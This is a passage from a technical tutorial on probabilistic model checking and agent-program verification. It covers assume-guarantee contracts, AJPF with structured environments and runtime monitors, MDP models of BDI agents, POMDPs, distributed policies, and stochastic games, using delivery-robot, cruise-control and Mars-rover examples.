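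The two statements above the line imply the one below it, and $\mathit{true}$ means no assumption. The barrier opens at each step with probability 0.5, so it meets the three-step deadline with probability 0.875, and the rule guarantees that the battery lasts with probability at least 0.775. A direct calculation on the combined model gives 0.974. The contract gives a much weaker bound because it uses only one fact about the barrier, and the worst policy can make the opening time depend on the battery's state, which the real barrier cannot do.

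The checker can work with smaller models because it never has to build the combined one. Forejt and colleagues expect large savings if the automaton for $A$ is much smaller than $M_1$. In an extended version of the 2010 paper, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues report case studies that conventional probabilistic verification could not handle.

In the original method, someone has to find a suitable assumption by hand. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) automates this with a learning algorithm. This helps when both components have models, but not when one is a barrier known only from its manual. The 2010 framework also excludes "the barrier eventually opens", which is not a safety property. *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) presents a later version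 as an extension of PRISM, and the tutorial cites it for assumptions that include liveness properties.

### The models side by side

The tools in the table include FLLOAT and LTLf2DFA, which Brafman and De Giacomo recommend for turning formulas over finite histories into automata, and Ymer, the statistical model checker from Younes's thesis.

| Approach | What it can state about the barrier | Probabilities | What a program can decide | Tools |
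|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular decision process | deadlines in steps, orders of events, anything a finite automaton can track | needed for every outcome | the same as for a finite MDP, after a compilation that can be doubly exponential | FLLOAT or LTLf2DFA, then any MDP checker |
| Non-Markovian rewards | nothing new, since the history affects only the score | those of the MDP | optimal policies for regular rewards on a finite MDP | research code for reward monitors |
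| Generalized semi-Markov decision process | any distribution over delays in seconds | needed for every delay | whether one policy meets a threshold, with a small chance of error | Ymer |
| Exponential phases | approximate delays, but no strict deadline | needed for every delay | properties of the approximation, if the phases are few enough | PRISM, once the policy is fixed |
| Probabilistic timed automaton | earliest and latest times in seconds | kept for random outcomes, not needed for delays | exact minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a location | PRISM, mcsta |
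| Assume-guarantee contract | a deadline or order of events, in later versions also "eventually" | kept in the robot's model, with one lower bound for the assumption | whether the contract holds, but not whether the real barrier meets the assumption | an extension of PRISM |

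## How do verifiers of agent programs describe the environment?

In the models so far, the verifier translated the robot's program into part of an MDP. Researchers who verify agent programs often run the program's actual code inside a model checker instead, and describe the environment only through what the program can perceive. This description usually contains choices but no probabilities, and it can include some facts about time fairly easily.

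### Agent programs and their model checker

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs and goals. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing at the moment. The programmer writes a library of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. In the style of Gwendolen, a BDI language made for verification, the delivery robot could have these two:

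```
+!deliver : {open}  <- perf(cross);
+!deliver : {~open} <- perf(request), *open, perf(cross);
```

Both plans respond to a new goal, `deliver`. The robot uses the first if it believes the barrier is open. Otherwise it uses the second, in which it makes a request, suspends the plan until it believes `open`, and then crosses.

In each cycle, the program polls the environment for perceptions, turns them into beliefs, selects an intention, finds a plan if the intention has none yet, and carries out one step. A separate component, the abstraction engine, converts continuous sensor data such as the angle of the barrier into predicates such as `open`.

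*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) proposes verifying a robot's decisions separately from its motors and the physical world. The verifier proves $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{B}\,\neg\text{collision}$ instead of $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$, where $\mathsf{B}$ means "the robot believes". This ensures that the robot never knowingly chooses a collision. If a faulty sensor reports `open` while the barrier is down, the robot may still drive into it without violating the property. The method relies on a separate analysis of the control system to establish what the actions actually do.

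The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) builds on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try another continuation, until it has tried them all. The interpreters for the BDI languages are Java programs, so AJPF can check the agent's own code and nobody has to build a model of it by hand. Checking a program this way is typically much slower than checking a model. Properties are LTL formulas with extra operators for beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and perceptions. For a rescue robot, one such property is that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them.

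### Any perception at any time

Whenever the program polls for perceptions, the checker must supply them. In an unstructured environment, the checker tries every subset of the predicates that the program can perceive. The running example in this literature is a cruise control that perceives four predicates: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The checker therefore tries $2^4 = 16$ subsets at each poll, including those in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time.

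If this search finds no violation, the property holds "no matter what" the agent perceives, as Dennis and colleagues put it. The real world can only produce sequences of perceptions that the checker has already tried, so verifying the property requires no knowledge of drivers or barriers. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may depend on perceptions that never occur in practice.

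The search grows quickly. Five queries allow $16^5$, or 1,048,576, sequences of perceptions, and each additional predicate doubles the number of subsets per query. AJPF detects program states it has already visited, so it doesn't follow every sequence to the end. But different perceptions lead to different beliefs and intentions, which multiply the number of program states.

The Java code for such an environment picks a subset of perceptions with a method called a random integer generator. The name is slightly misleading, because during a check AJPF explores every integer the method could return instead of drawing one. The environment therefore behaves like an MDP in which every perception is a nondeterministic choice, without probabilities.

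Treating the 16 subsets as equally likely would make the check far weaker. One property of the cruise control is

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(\mathsf{B}\,\text{safe} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,(\mathsf{B}\,\text{safe} \vee \mathsf{B}\,\text{braking})\bigr),$$

which requires that once the car has believed it is safe, it never stays forever in a condition where it neither believes it is safe nor believes it is braking. If each subset arrived with probability 1/16, the car would perceive `safe` infinitely often with probability 1. The property would then hold with probability 1 for every program that keeps polling, even one that never brakes.

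Facts about the environment can be added after the search, as logical formulas. Suppose AJPF proves that if the robot makes a request and later believes that the barrier is open, it eventually crosses. Suppose also that the manufacturer promises that every request leads to an opening, and that the sensors report openings correctly. Together these imply that every request eventually leads to a crossing. Dennis and colleagues recommend this approach because it keeps the assumptions visible, whereas even the people who build an executable model can overlook the assumptions inside it. Formulas can also state that something eventually happens, which the transitions of a finite model cannot express. However, assumptions added after the search do not reduce the number of states it must cover.

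### When, before and cause

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, restrict the perceptions before the search begins. They call the result a structured environment. Its designer lists constraints in a small language that resembles English. Suppose the delivery robot perceives three things: the barrier is open, a green light on it is on, and a lamp confirms that it has received a request. Three constraints for this robot could be:

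```
when robot believes green it believes open
robot performs request before believing open
the action request causes robot to believe lamp
```

The first constraint applies at every moment and rules out a green light while the barrier is closed. The second concerns only the order of events. It has no effect after the robot's first request, so the barrier may open again later without a new one. The third requires the lamp to come on as the direct result of a request.

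A compiler turns the constraints into trace expressions. A trace expression denotes a set of allowed event sequences, and the events here are the appearance of a belief, its removal, and the performance of an action. The expression $e{:}\tau$ stands for the event $e$ followed by any sequence in $\tau$, and $\vee$ is a choice between two expressions. Other operators intersect two sets of sequences, join sequences end to end, interleave them in any order, or apply an expression only to selected events. Leaving out events that do not concern the constraint, the second one becomes

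$$\mathit{Before} = (\text{request}{:}\mathit{All}) \vee (\text{other}{:}\mathit{Before}),$$

where "other" matches any event except a request or the appearance of `open`, and $\mathit{All}$ accepts everything. The third becomes

$$\mathit{Cause} = (\text{request}{:}\mathit{Due}) \vee (\text{other}{:}\mathit{Cause}), \qquad \mathit{Due} = \text{lamp}{:}\mathit{Cause},$$

where "other" now matches any action except a request, and the removal of `lamp`. After a request, the only relevant event that $\mathit{Due}$ accepts is the lamp.

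One program translates the expression into a Java environment for AJPF that generates only the allowed perceptions. Another uses the same expression as a runtime monitor, which follows the events of the running system. After each event, the monitor replaces the expression with what remains of it. If the current expression does not allow an event, the monitor reports an error. It can therefore report when the environment breaks an assumption on which the verification depends.

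Trace expressions can also describe sets of traces that LTL cannot. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a rover that collects some number of soil samples and must later leave the same number at its base. A finite MDP cannot represent this constraint, for the same reason that it cannot count barrier requests without limit. A monitor can keep the exact count because it follows only one run, but a model checker would need an approximation that allows some extra runs. The English-like language doesn't yet include such constraints.

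It also has no form for "within three steps" or "eventually", though a trace expression could spell out a deadline event by event. "Eventually" is a liveness property, so no monitor can detect its violation, and some monitoring logics have a third truth value, "inconclusive". A monitor can detect violations of the when, before and cause constraints because they are all safety properties.

### The same constraints in an MDP

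An MDP can express all three constraints. The robot's three predicates give eight sets of perceptions, and in the unstructured environment each set can follow any other. In this example, the robot has two actions, *request* and *wait*, and its next perceptions are a nondeterministic choice.

| Constraints | Change to the MDP | States | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 8 | 128 |
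| when green, open | delete the two states with a green light and a closed barrier | 6 | 72 |
| also: request before open | add one bit for "the robot has made a request" | 8 | 88 |
| also: request causes lamp | let *request* lead only to states with the lamp on | 8 | 64 |

The *when* constraint reduces the number of states. The *before* constraint requires one bit of memory, which adds only two states here because the barrier is always closed and the light is never green while the bit is unset. The Java environment likewise uses a Boolean variable that it sets when the first event occurs.

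For the cause constraint, the Java environment stores the agent's last action, because it generates the perceptions only after the agent has acted. An MDP's transitions already depend on the action, so it doesn't need this memory if the lamp comes on in the next state. If the lamp could take up to three steps, the modeller would need a counter, as for the barrier's deadline.

The table applies to models in which perceptions are choices. If the modeller has given them probabilities instead, deleting a state means that its probability must be divided among the remaining states. For example, if the model showed a green light on a closed barrier with probability 0.02, the `when` constraint reduces this to 0 but provides no rule for dividing the 0.02 among the other states.

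Handling `when` constraints is harder for the monitor than for the model because an MDP moves from one complete set of perceptions to another, while the monitor receives changes one at a time. If the abstraction engine reports the green light just before the open barrier, the monitor detects a violation even though both reports describe the same instant. The engine must therefore report `open` before `green`, and withdraw `green` before `open` when the barrier closes.

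### The cruise control experiments

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues first tested structured environments on the cruise control, using handwritten trace expressions. The 2021 version uses the English-like language. In both, the agent's goal is for the car to be at the speed limit. It accelerates if it believes that accelerating is safe and the driver isn't using either pedal, and it brakes when it no longer believes that the car is safe. AJPF proved the property about safety and braking given above in all four environments.

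| Version | Assumptions about the driver | States | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| 2018 | never presses both pedals; accelerates only when safe | 1,677 | 8:22 |
| 2021 | none | 7,378 | 12:07 |
| 2021 | accelerates only when safe; accelerates before the car reaches the limit | 2,947 | 4:33 |

The two versions have different numbers of states even without assumptions, so only comparisons within a version are informative. The constraints reduced the number of states to 34% and the time to 26% of their unconstrained values in the 2018 version, and to 40% and 38% in the 2021 version. In both versions, an environment generated from a trace expression without constraints produced exactly as many states as the hand-written unstructured one, which is some evidence that the translation works.

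The savings depend on assumptions that need checking. Ferrando and colleagues explain the 2021 "before" constraint by saying that a car must accelerate to reach the speed limit. But the constraint requires the driver to accelerate, and this car can accelerate on its own. A cruise control would violate the constraint if it took the car to the limit while the driver's feet were off the pedals, which is normal behavior for a cruise control. The language can express the intended fact more accurately as "car performs accelerate before believing at_speed_limit".

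The assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe makes the structured environment exclude both reckless drivers and hazards that appear during acceleration. If another car pulls in front while the driver is accelerating, `safe` disappears before the driver can stop accelerating. The monitor's trace expression doesn't accept this event, because the driver would then be accelerating when it is not safe.

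In another experiment, whether the property held depended on this assumption. The original cruise control may override the driver, and Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it could not. The property is then false in the unstructured environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can stop the car from ever braking. It is still true in the structured environment, which has no such driver. When they ran the verified program in a motorway simulator, they could cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged an error at the moment they accelerated.

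The proof was correct, but only for drivers who behave better than the ones the system encountered. The monitor can signal that the system has left the conditions under which the proof holds, but it can't repair the proof or avoid the crash by itself. During testing, the developers can then correct the assumption and verify the program again. After deployment, the system needs a way to respond to the warning, such as handing control to a human or a failsafe.

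### The Mars rover

The constraints saved time in checking the cruise control, but a simulation of the Curiosity rover could not be checked without them. The agent patrols four waypoints and operates the rover's wheels, arm and camera mast. The property to verify is that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with the mast open and the arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second with the mast closed and the arm open.

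The agent has eight predicates, so an unstructured environment offers 256 sets of perceptions at each query. With this environment, AJPF ran out of memory and crashed. Ferrando and colleagues then added nine constraints:

- Three before constraints require the wheels, the mast and the arm to be ready before the rover can perceive that it has completed a movement.
- Two when constraints prevent it from perceiving the mast, or the arm, as open and closed at once.
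- Four cause constraints guarantee that commands to open or close the mast and the arm succeed.

The "when" constraints alone leave 144 of the 256 sets. Right after a command to open the mast, the "cause" constraint reduces these to at most 48. With all nine constraints, AJPF explored 10,438 states and verified the property in 51 seconds.

The environment still allows behaviour that a real mast would not show, which can only make the check stricter. A cause constraint fixes the result of a command but doesn't require the result to last, so the mast may appear closed at a later query without any command to close it. An MDP would allow the same behaviour if its modeller left the mast's later positions as choices.

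To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail to open in the simulator. The agent sent the command to open the mast but never received the belief that it was open. When the agent next ordered the wheels to turn right, the monitor reported an error, because the only event it could accept after the mast command was the mast's opening.

The error therefore appeared at the next action, not at the failure. The cause constraint has no deadline, so the monitor cannot distinguish a mast that has not opened yet from one that never will. If the rover had only kept waiting, the monitor would have had no event to reject and would have reported the missing belief only if the system had terminated.

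The monitor took on average about 0.68 milliseconds per event for the rover and about 0.5 milliseconds for the cruise control, on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. These times did not increase over traces of up to about 500 events, and the monitor hardly changed the system's memory use. This is expected because the trace expressions for these constraints never grow as events arrive, whereas an expression that counts samples without limit would have to.

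Both experiments used simulators. Ferrando and colleagues do not prove that the generated Java environment matches its trace expression, and leave that proof to future work. In their printed code patterns, the program adds no perceptions if it has picked a forbidden set. That would be harmless for a before constraint, but after a mast command it would omit the belief that the cause constraint requires, so this case needs separate treatment. They also note that a violation is not always dangerous. For example, a driver may press both pedals without causing an accident, and the monitor doesn't distinguish this from a serious failure.

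### Agent programs as MDPs

The rover's cause constraints cannot describe a mast that works only most of the time. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, uses probabilities to describe actions that may fail. It translates programs in CAN, a language that covers the main features of BDI agents, into MDPs.

A state of the MDP for a CAN program consists of the events the agent has yet to handle, its current beliefs, and its partly executed plans. Each rule for running the program becomes an MDP action, available whenever the rule applies. If a rule can be used in several ways, for instance because two plans fit the same event, each way becomes its own action. Most of these actions have a single outcome, but for those in which the program acts on the world, the programmer supplies a probability distribution over the resulting changes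 in belief. The BigraphER tool builds the MDP and exports it to PRISM and Storm.

The choices in the CAN model's MDP are which event the agent handles next, which plan it selects and which of its intentions it advances. In AJPF, the agent selects intentions by a fixed rule, and the free choice is which perceptions the environment supplies. A minimum probability in the CAN model is therefore the probability under the worst schedule for the agent's own tasks, and the environment appears only as the random outcomes of actions. If the environment's perceptions were choices too, the same policy would control both the agent's schedule and the environment.

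In one case study, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving each fail with probability 0.3 if the robot uses a cheap bag and 0.1 if it uses an expensive one. Each product has a deadline, and the robot can use the cheap bag only if enough time remains.

| Both products reach storage | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| with any bags | 0.6561 |
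| with at least one cheap bag | 0.3969 |
| with two cheap bags | 0 |

The first number is $0.9^4$, because two expensive bags involve four actions that each succeed with probability 0.9. The second is $0.7^2 \cdot 0.9^2$. Two cheap bags would succeed with probability $0.7^4 = 0.2401$ if time were unlimited, but no schedule wraps both products early enough. The minimum probability with any bags is 0, because some schedules miss the deadlines. PRISM also returns the best schedule, which wraps the more urgent product first, then the other, and then moves both to storage.

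This model represents time with two numerical beliefs, which start at 10 and 14 and decrease by one whenever the agent selects an event or advances an intention. Archibald and colleagues caution that these beliefs "should not be viewed as general support clocks in an MDP". They are step counters, like the one that set the barrier's deadline, and they count the agent's own steps. A product on a real production line decays at the same speed whether the agent takes two steps in a second or twenty. The modeller would need to know how long each step takes to convert 10 and 14 into minutes.

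### How often the mast fails

Suppose engineers know that the rover's mast fails to open on one command in 100. In an MDP, the command leads to an open mast with probability 0.99 and to a stuck one with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability that the mast opens on all of 100 commands is $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. Engineers can use this figure to decide whether the rover needs a second camera.

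A trace expression cannot express the 0.01 probability of failure. The mast never fails if the expression includes the cause constraint, and may fail every time if it doesn't. A more elaborate expression could allow at most two failures in a row, but it still wouldn't specify how often the mast fails. It would also rule out three failures in a row, which have a probability of one in a million under the engineers' figure.

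On the other hand, a cause constraint is easier to check against the real rover, because a single failed command refutes it, as in the experiment with the simulator. The same failure is no evidence of a mistake in an MDP in which each command has a 1% chance of failing. Five or more failures in 100 commands would be suspicious, since their probability under the model is only about 0.3%, but they would not strictly violate the model.

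One MDP can use both kinds of knowledge. It can keep a bit for each component that has to be ready before the rover moves, exclude states in which the mast is both open and closed, and give the mast command its 1% failure rate. If nobody knows how long movements take, the MDP can leave when a movement ends as a nondeterministic choice with a fairness condition, like the guard's decision to raise the barrier.

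## What changes when other agents are part of the environment?

A mast that sticks on one command in 100 has no goals and, in the model above, no memory of earlier commands. Another robot in the yard may have its own parcel to deliver, and it may treat the delivery robot differently depending on what happened at their last meeting. A modeller can describe such a robot with choices, with probabilities or as a second player, and can use each description to answer different questions.

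### One meeting, three models

Suppose the delivery robot must reach the door by noon and can take either a narrow lane or a ring road. The ring road gets it there on time with probability 0.8. In the lane it meets another robot, which either yields, leaving the delivery robot on time with probability 0.95, or blocks the way and makes it late. In the yard's logs, the other robot yields nine times out of ten.

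| Model | Who makes the choices | Best probability of being on time | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MDP with a joint controller | one policy, for both robots | 0.95 | what the two robots can achieve together |
| Other robot folded into the probabilities | one policy, for the delivery robot | 0.855 | how well the delivery robot can do against this particular robot |
| Stochastic game | one policy per robot | 0.8 | what the delivery robot can guarantee, whatever the other one does |

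In the joint model, the best policy sends the delivery robot into the lane and makes the other robot yield, which is sensible if one operator controls both robots. In the second model, the lane succeeds with probability $0.9 \cdot 0.95 = 0.855$, which still beats the ring road, but this figure is valid only while the other robot behaves the same way. A software update could change that behavior. In the game, the other robot may always block, so entering the lane has no guaranteed chance of success and the delivery robot takes the ring road.

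A verifier who already has the delivery robot's program can write it into the MDP and compute the minimum over all policies, which is 0 if the program takes the lane and 0.8 if it takes the ring road. The verifier needs the game only when the delivery robot's choices are still open, for example to find out whether any program could guarantee 0.9.

If the programs of all the agents are fixed, the joint MDP becomes a Markov chain. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) uses this to check groups of trained neural networks that act in turn. It adds a variable to the state that records whose turn it is. A wrapper passes each state to that agent's network, and the model checker adds only the successors of the action the network picks to the model.

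Fixing each agent's choices to those of its trained network keeps the model small. In a simplified Pokémon battle with 20 hit points and one healing item left, the chain had 6,720 states, and the checker took 401 seconds to find that the first player uses the item with probability 0.65. On the full MDP, with all choices open, the checker ran out of memory at 31,502,736 states. Even with the choices fixed, the check of a full battle from 100 hit points did not finish within 24 hours. In another game, where three agents collect coins on a grid of 16 cells, the probability of a collision was 0.36. These figures describe the particular networks that Gross trained. If a network's policy is random, the method replaces it with the most probable action in each state, so the checked agents may behave differently from the deployed ones.

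### A robot that takes turns

Including another robot's behaviour in the transition probabilities assumes that this behaviour depends only on the model's current state. Suppose instead that the robot yields at every other meeting and refuses at the rest.

Suppose a delivery robot repeatedly meets another robot that alternates between yielding and refusing to yield. A modeller who looks only at frequencies will give the other robot a yielding probability of 0.5 at every meeting. The model then predicts two refusals in a row with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$, but the true probability is 0. If the delivery robot's battery can survive one refusal but not two in a row, the model predicts that one pair of meetings in four will drain it, which never happens. The model can also be too optimistic. If a job requires the other robot to yield twice in a row, the model gives the job a 25% chance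 of success, but it always fails.

Adding one bit of memory to the state fixes the model. The modeller splits the state *meeting* into *meeting-Y*, where the other robot will yield, and *meeting-R*, where it will refuse, and flips the bit after each meeting. Each outcome now has probability 1 in its own state. The 0.5 in the first model reflected the modeller's ignorance of the bit, because the other robot behaves deterministically.

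The same repair works for any agent with a finite-memory policy. If the policy has $m$ modes, the modeller pairs each state with a mode, which gives at most $m$ times as many states. This is the product construction again, with the other agent's policy in place of the automaton. But the modeller must know the modes in advance, and an agent that keeps learning may have no manageable set of them. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) surveys models from MDPs to stochastic games and notes the limitation that none of them can represent agents that learn and adapt.

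### The bit that the delivery robot cannot see

The repaired MDP is accurate, but its policies can depend on the whole state, including the other robot's bit. Suppose the delivery robot can enter the lane or hold back at each meeting. If it enters while the other robot refuses to yield, both get stuck for good. If it holds back, it sees whether the other robot stops or drives on, and it can try again at the next meeting. In the repaired MDP, the best policy enters exactly when the bit is set to "yield" and gets through with probability 1, but the real robot has no sensor for the other robot's memory.

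Its problem is therefore a partially observable MDP (POMDP), like that of the barrier with the hidden jam. A policy must make the same decision after any two histories with the same observations and actions. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues define, states with the same observation must also offer the same actions, because otherwise the available actions would distinguish the states.

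Here *meeting-Y* and *meeting-R* produce the same observation. Suppose each is equally likely at the first meeting. A memoryless policy enters with the same probability $p$ every time. Let $a$ be its probability of getting through from *meeting-Y* and $b$ from *meeting-R*. Then

$$a = p + (1-p)\,b, \qquad b = (1-p)\,a,$$

which gives $a = 1/(2-p)$ and $b = (1-p)/(2-p)$. Their average is 0.5 for every $p$ above 0, so no choice of $p$ is better than a coin toss. A policy with one bit of its own does much better. It holds back until the other robot has just refused and enters at the next meeting. It gets through with probability 1, at the third meeting at the latest.

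The delivery robot succeeds because it can infer the hidden bit from what it has seen. It can no longer do this with certainty if the other robot also takes turns with a third robot out of sight. Suppose one such meeting occurs with probability 0.1 between two meetings with the delivery robot. After a refusal, the other robot will yield to the delivery robot next time with probability 0.9, and further observation cannot raise this figure. The best achievable probability of getting through is therefore 0.9, while the MDP with the visible bit still gives 1. If the unseen meeting has probability 0.5, the delivery robot cannot distinguish the other robot's behaviour from independent coin tosses, so the memoryless model with its 0.5 is exactly right for what the delivery robot observes.

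The delivery robot's estimate of the hidden state, such as "yield with probability 0.9", is called its belief. A checker can turn a POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, but this MDP has uncountably many states, and the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, as noted for regular decision processes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a method that examines a finite grid of beliefs and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability. If the bounds are too far apart, the user refines the grid and repeats the analysis. Other methods limit the policy's memory.

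They also give an example on the six-cell grid from the beginning, where the robot has to reach a goal without entering a hazard. If the robot cannot tell two of the cells apart, a policy that always goes the same way in both has no chance of success. Going east twice and then south works better, because the second attempt to go east makes the robot more likely to have reached the right cell.

### Policies that know too much

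A single robot's POMDP limits what one policy can observe. When a modeller combines several components into one MDP, each component has its own limits on what it can observe, but an ordinary policy chooses every component's actions based on the complete state.

Giro and D'Argenio (2007), in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, illustrate this with two men, one of whom tosses a coin while the other guesses the result. In the combined MDP, where the toss is random and the guess is a choice, a policy can wait to see the result and then choose the matching guess, so the maximum probability of a correct guess is 1. If the first man hides the coin, the real maximum is 1/2. The assume-guarantee contract for the barrier had the same weakness, because its worst policy used the state of a battery that the barrier could not sense to time the opening.

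In verification, this error may lead the verifier to reject a safe system, but a guarantee that holds despite the extra behaviour also holds in reality, as with the barrier's capped request counter. The error is more troublesome in synthesis, because the program may return a joint policy that no group of separate robots can carry out.

The remedy seems obvious. Each component $A$ gets its own policy $\eta_A$, which depends only on the part of the history that $A$ can observe, and the components randomise independently. If $\sigma$ is the full history and $\sigma[A]$ is the part visible to $A$, the probability that the components choose the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is

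$$\eta_{A_1}(\sigma[A_1])(a_1) \cdot \ldots \cdot \eta_{A_n}(\sigma[A_n])(a_n).$$

A policy of this form is called distributed. In the coin example, every distributed policy guesses correctly with probability 1/2.

Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute the maximum probability of reaching a set of states under distributed policies, or even approximate it within a given error. For ordinary policies, the same problem takes polynomial time.

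Their proof starts from a known result about probabilistic automata. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter and changes its state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Approximating the highest probability with which any word leads to the accepting state is undecidable. The connection can be seen in a system with two components, one that behaves like the automaton and one that supplies the letters without seeing the automaton's state. The supplier receives no information during the run, so a deterministic policy for it is a word fixed in advance. Finding the best distributed policy then means finding the best word. An ordinary policy can choose each letter based on the automaton's current state, which makes the problem easy.

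The problem becomes decidable when the number of steps is limited. Giro and D'Argenio (2009), in *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems*, show that randomisation does not raise the maximum that distributed policies can attain, so a checker could try all the deterministic ones. But suppose a component chooses between two actions at each step and then receives one new bit of information. Over $k$ steps it has $2^{2^k - 1}$ deterministic policies, or about two billion for five steps and $9 \times 10^{18}$ for six.

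Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti (2014), in *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, partly address this problem by using an ordinary model checker and refining the analysis with its counterexamples, which brings the computed bounds closer to the distributed values. The undecidability result rules out a general procedure that always reaches a required precision.

### What a coalition can ensure

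In a stochastic game, each agent has its own policy, and the agents' goals can conflict. In the simplest kind, the turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there.

The logic rPATL describes what groups of players can achieve. It adds a coalition operator to the $\mathsf{P}$ operator of PCTL and also covers expected rewards. The formula

$$\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle\, \mathsf{P}_{\geq p}[\psi]$$

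means that the players in the coalition $C$ have policies under which $\psi$ holds with probability at least $p$, whatever policies the other players use. In the lane example, the delivery robot alone can ensure that it is on time with probability at least 0.8, but not 0.9. The coalition of both robots can ensure 0.9. An empty coalition makes no choices, so its formula requires $\psi$ to hold with the given probability under all policies, as in PCTL.

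To check the formula, Kwiatkowska and colleagues merge the members of $C$ into one player and all other agents into a second. For reachability properties, the checker applies the recursion from the PCTL check, but takes the maximum over actions in states that belong to $C$ and the minimum in all others. For LTL formulas, it solves a game on the product of the model and an automaton. Deciding reachability properties is in NP ∩ co-NP. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for these games, though one exists for MDPs.

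Games can include temporal facts about the other agents without any probabilities. Suppose we know only that the other robot never refuses twice in a row. The modeller adds a bit for "refused last time" and removes the action *refuse* from the states where the bit is set. The other robot can still yield at any meeting. If the delivery robot can safely try again after one refusal, it can now ensure that it gets through by the second meeting. It can also observe this bit, provided that the rule applies only to its own meetings with the other robot.

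Merging the players brings back the problem of hidden information, because every player in these games sees the full state. The coalition can therefore coordinate perfectly, and so can its opponents. The claim that the coalition can ensure $\psi$ may then be false for robots that can't see each other's memory. But opponents who share everything are a harsher test than separate robots with separate goals.

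### Simultaneous moves and equilibria

In a concurrent game, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's current choice. Suppose the two robots reach the lane together, and each either goes or yields. Each cell of the table gives the delivery robot's probability of being on time, then the other robot's.

| | Other robot goes | Other robot yields |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.8 |
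| Delivery robot yields | 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

If the delivery robot always goes, it has no guarantee of being on time, because the other robot may go too. If it always yields, it is on time with probability at least 0.6. If it goes with probability 1/6 and yields otherwise, it is on time with probability 2/3 whatever the other robot does. Optimal policies in concurrent games may therefore need to randomise, whereas deterministic ones are enough in turn-based games. In each round of value iteration, the checker solves a small linear program for every state to find the best mixture.

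The guarantee of 2/3 allows for an opponent that would ruin its own delivery to delay the other robot. Most robots in a yard are designed just to finish their own work. A Nash equilibrium describes such agents with a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. The table has two deterministic equilibria, in which one robot goes and the other yields. In a third, each robot goes with probability 1/3, and both are on time with probability 2/3.

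Kwiatkowska and colleagues select the equilibria with the highest sum of the players' values. Here those are the two deterministic equilibria, each with a sum of 1.8, compared with 4/3 for the third. They extend the logic with a formula that bounds this sum, and PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can check it for a restricted class of games. In their own example, two robots cross a row of three cells in opposite directions. If both try to enter the same cell, they crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise stay where they are. They give a formula that is true if both robots can reach their goals with probability 1, the second robot within ten steps and without a crash.

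Computing equilibria is harder than computing guarantees, because the checker has to find all the equilibria of a small game in every state and every round. Without a step bound, it is not known whether an exact equilibrium always exists. The definitions therefore allow approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy.

An equilibrium is weaker evidence of safety than a coalition's guarantee, because relying on it means assuming that the modeller knows the other robot's goal and that both robots follow the same equilibrium. If each robot follows the equilibrium that favours itself, both go and both are late. A faulty or hostile robot might not follow any equilibrium.

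### Robust guarantees with limited memory

The games so far have fixed probabilities and players who see everything. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its agents observe the state only partially, and the transition probabilities may differ from the modeller's figures, for example because they were estimated from data. Requirements are written in PATL, a logic with the same kind of coalition operator as rPATL. Checking PATL under partial observation is undecidable if agents have unlimited memory, so the paper limits each coalition member to a policy with at most $b$ modes. Agents outside the coalition have no such limit.

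Bounded memory can also mean remembering the last $k$ observations, but Berthon and colleagues show that a finite set of modes is strictly more powerful. In their example, a run passes through either a blue or a red state and then stays in a third state for a random number of steps. The agent must then choose the exit that matches the earlier colour. A policy with two modes succeeds with probability 1 because it stores the colour, while a policy that stores only the last $k$ states fails when the wait is too long. It fails for the same reason that no $k$-order MDP could describe the frozen winter road.

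Their main example has two companies that share a river. At each step, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If both treat it, the water quality rises one level, and if both discharge it, the quality falls one level. If only one company treats its wastewater while the quality is normal, the quality becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each. So when the quality is normal, a single company can ensure high quality at the next step with probability at least 0.5 by treating its wastewater.

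Suppose every probability may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The 0.5 may really be 0.45, so the claim fails for a single company. The two companies together can still ensure high quality with probability at least 0.95. A robust check detects when a requirement has no margin for error because its threshold equals the computed value.

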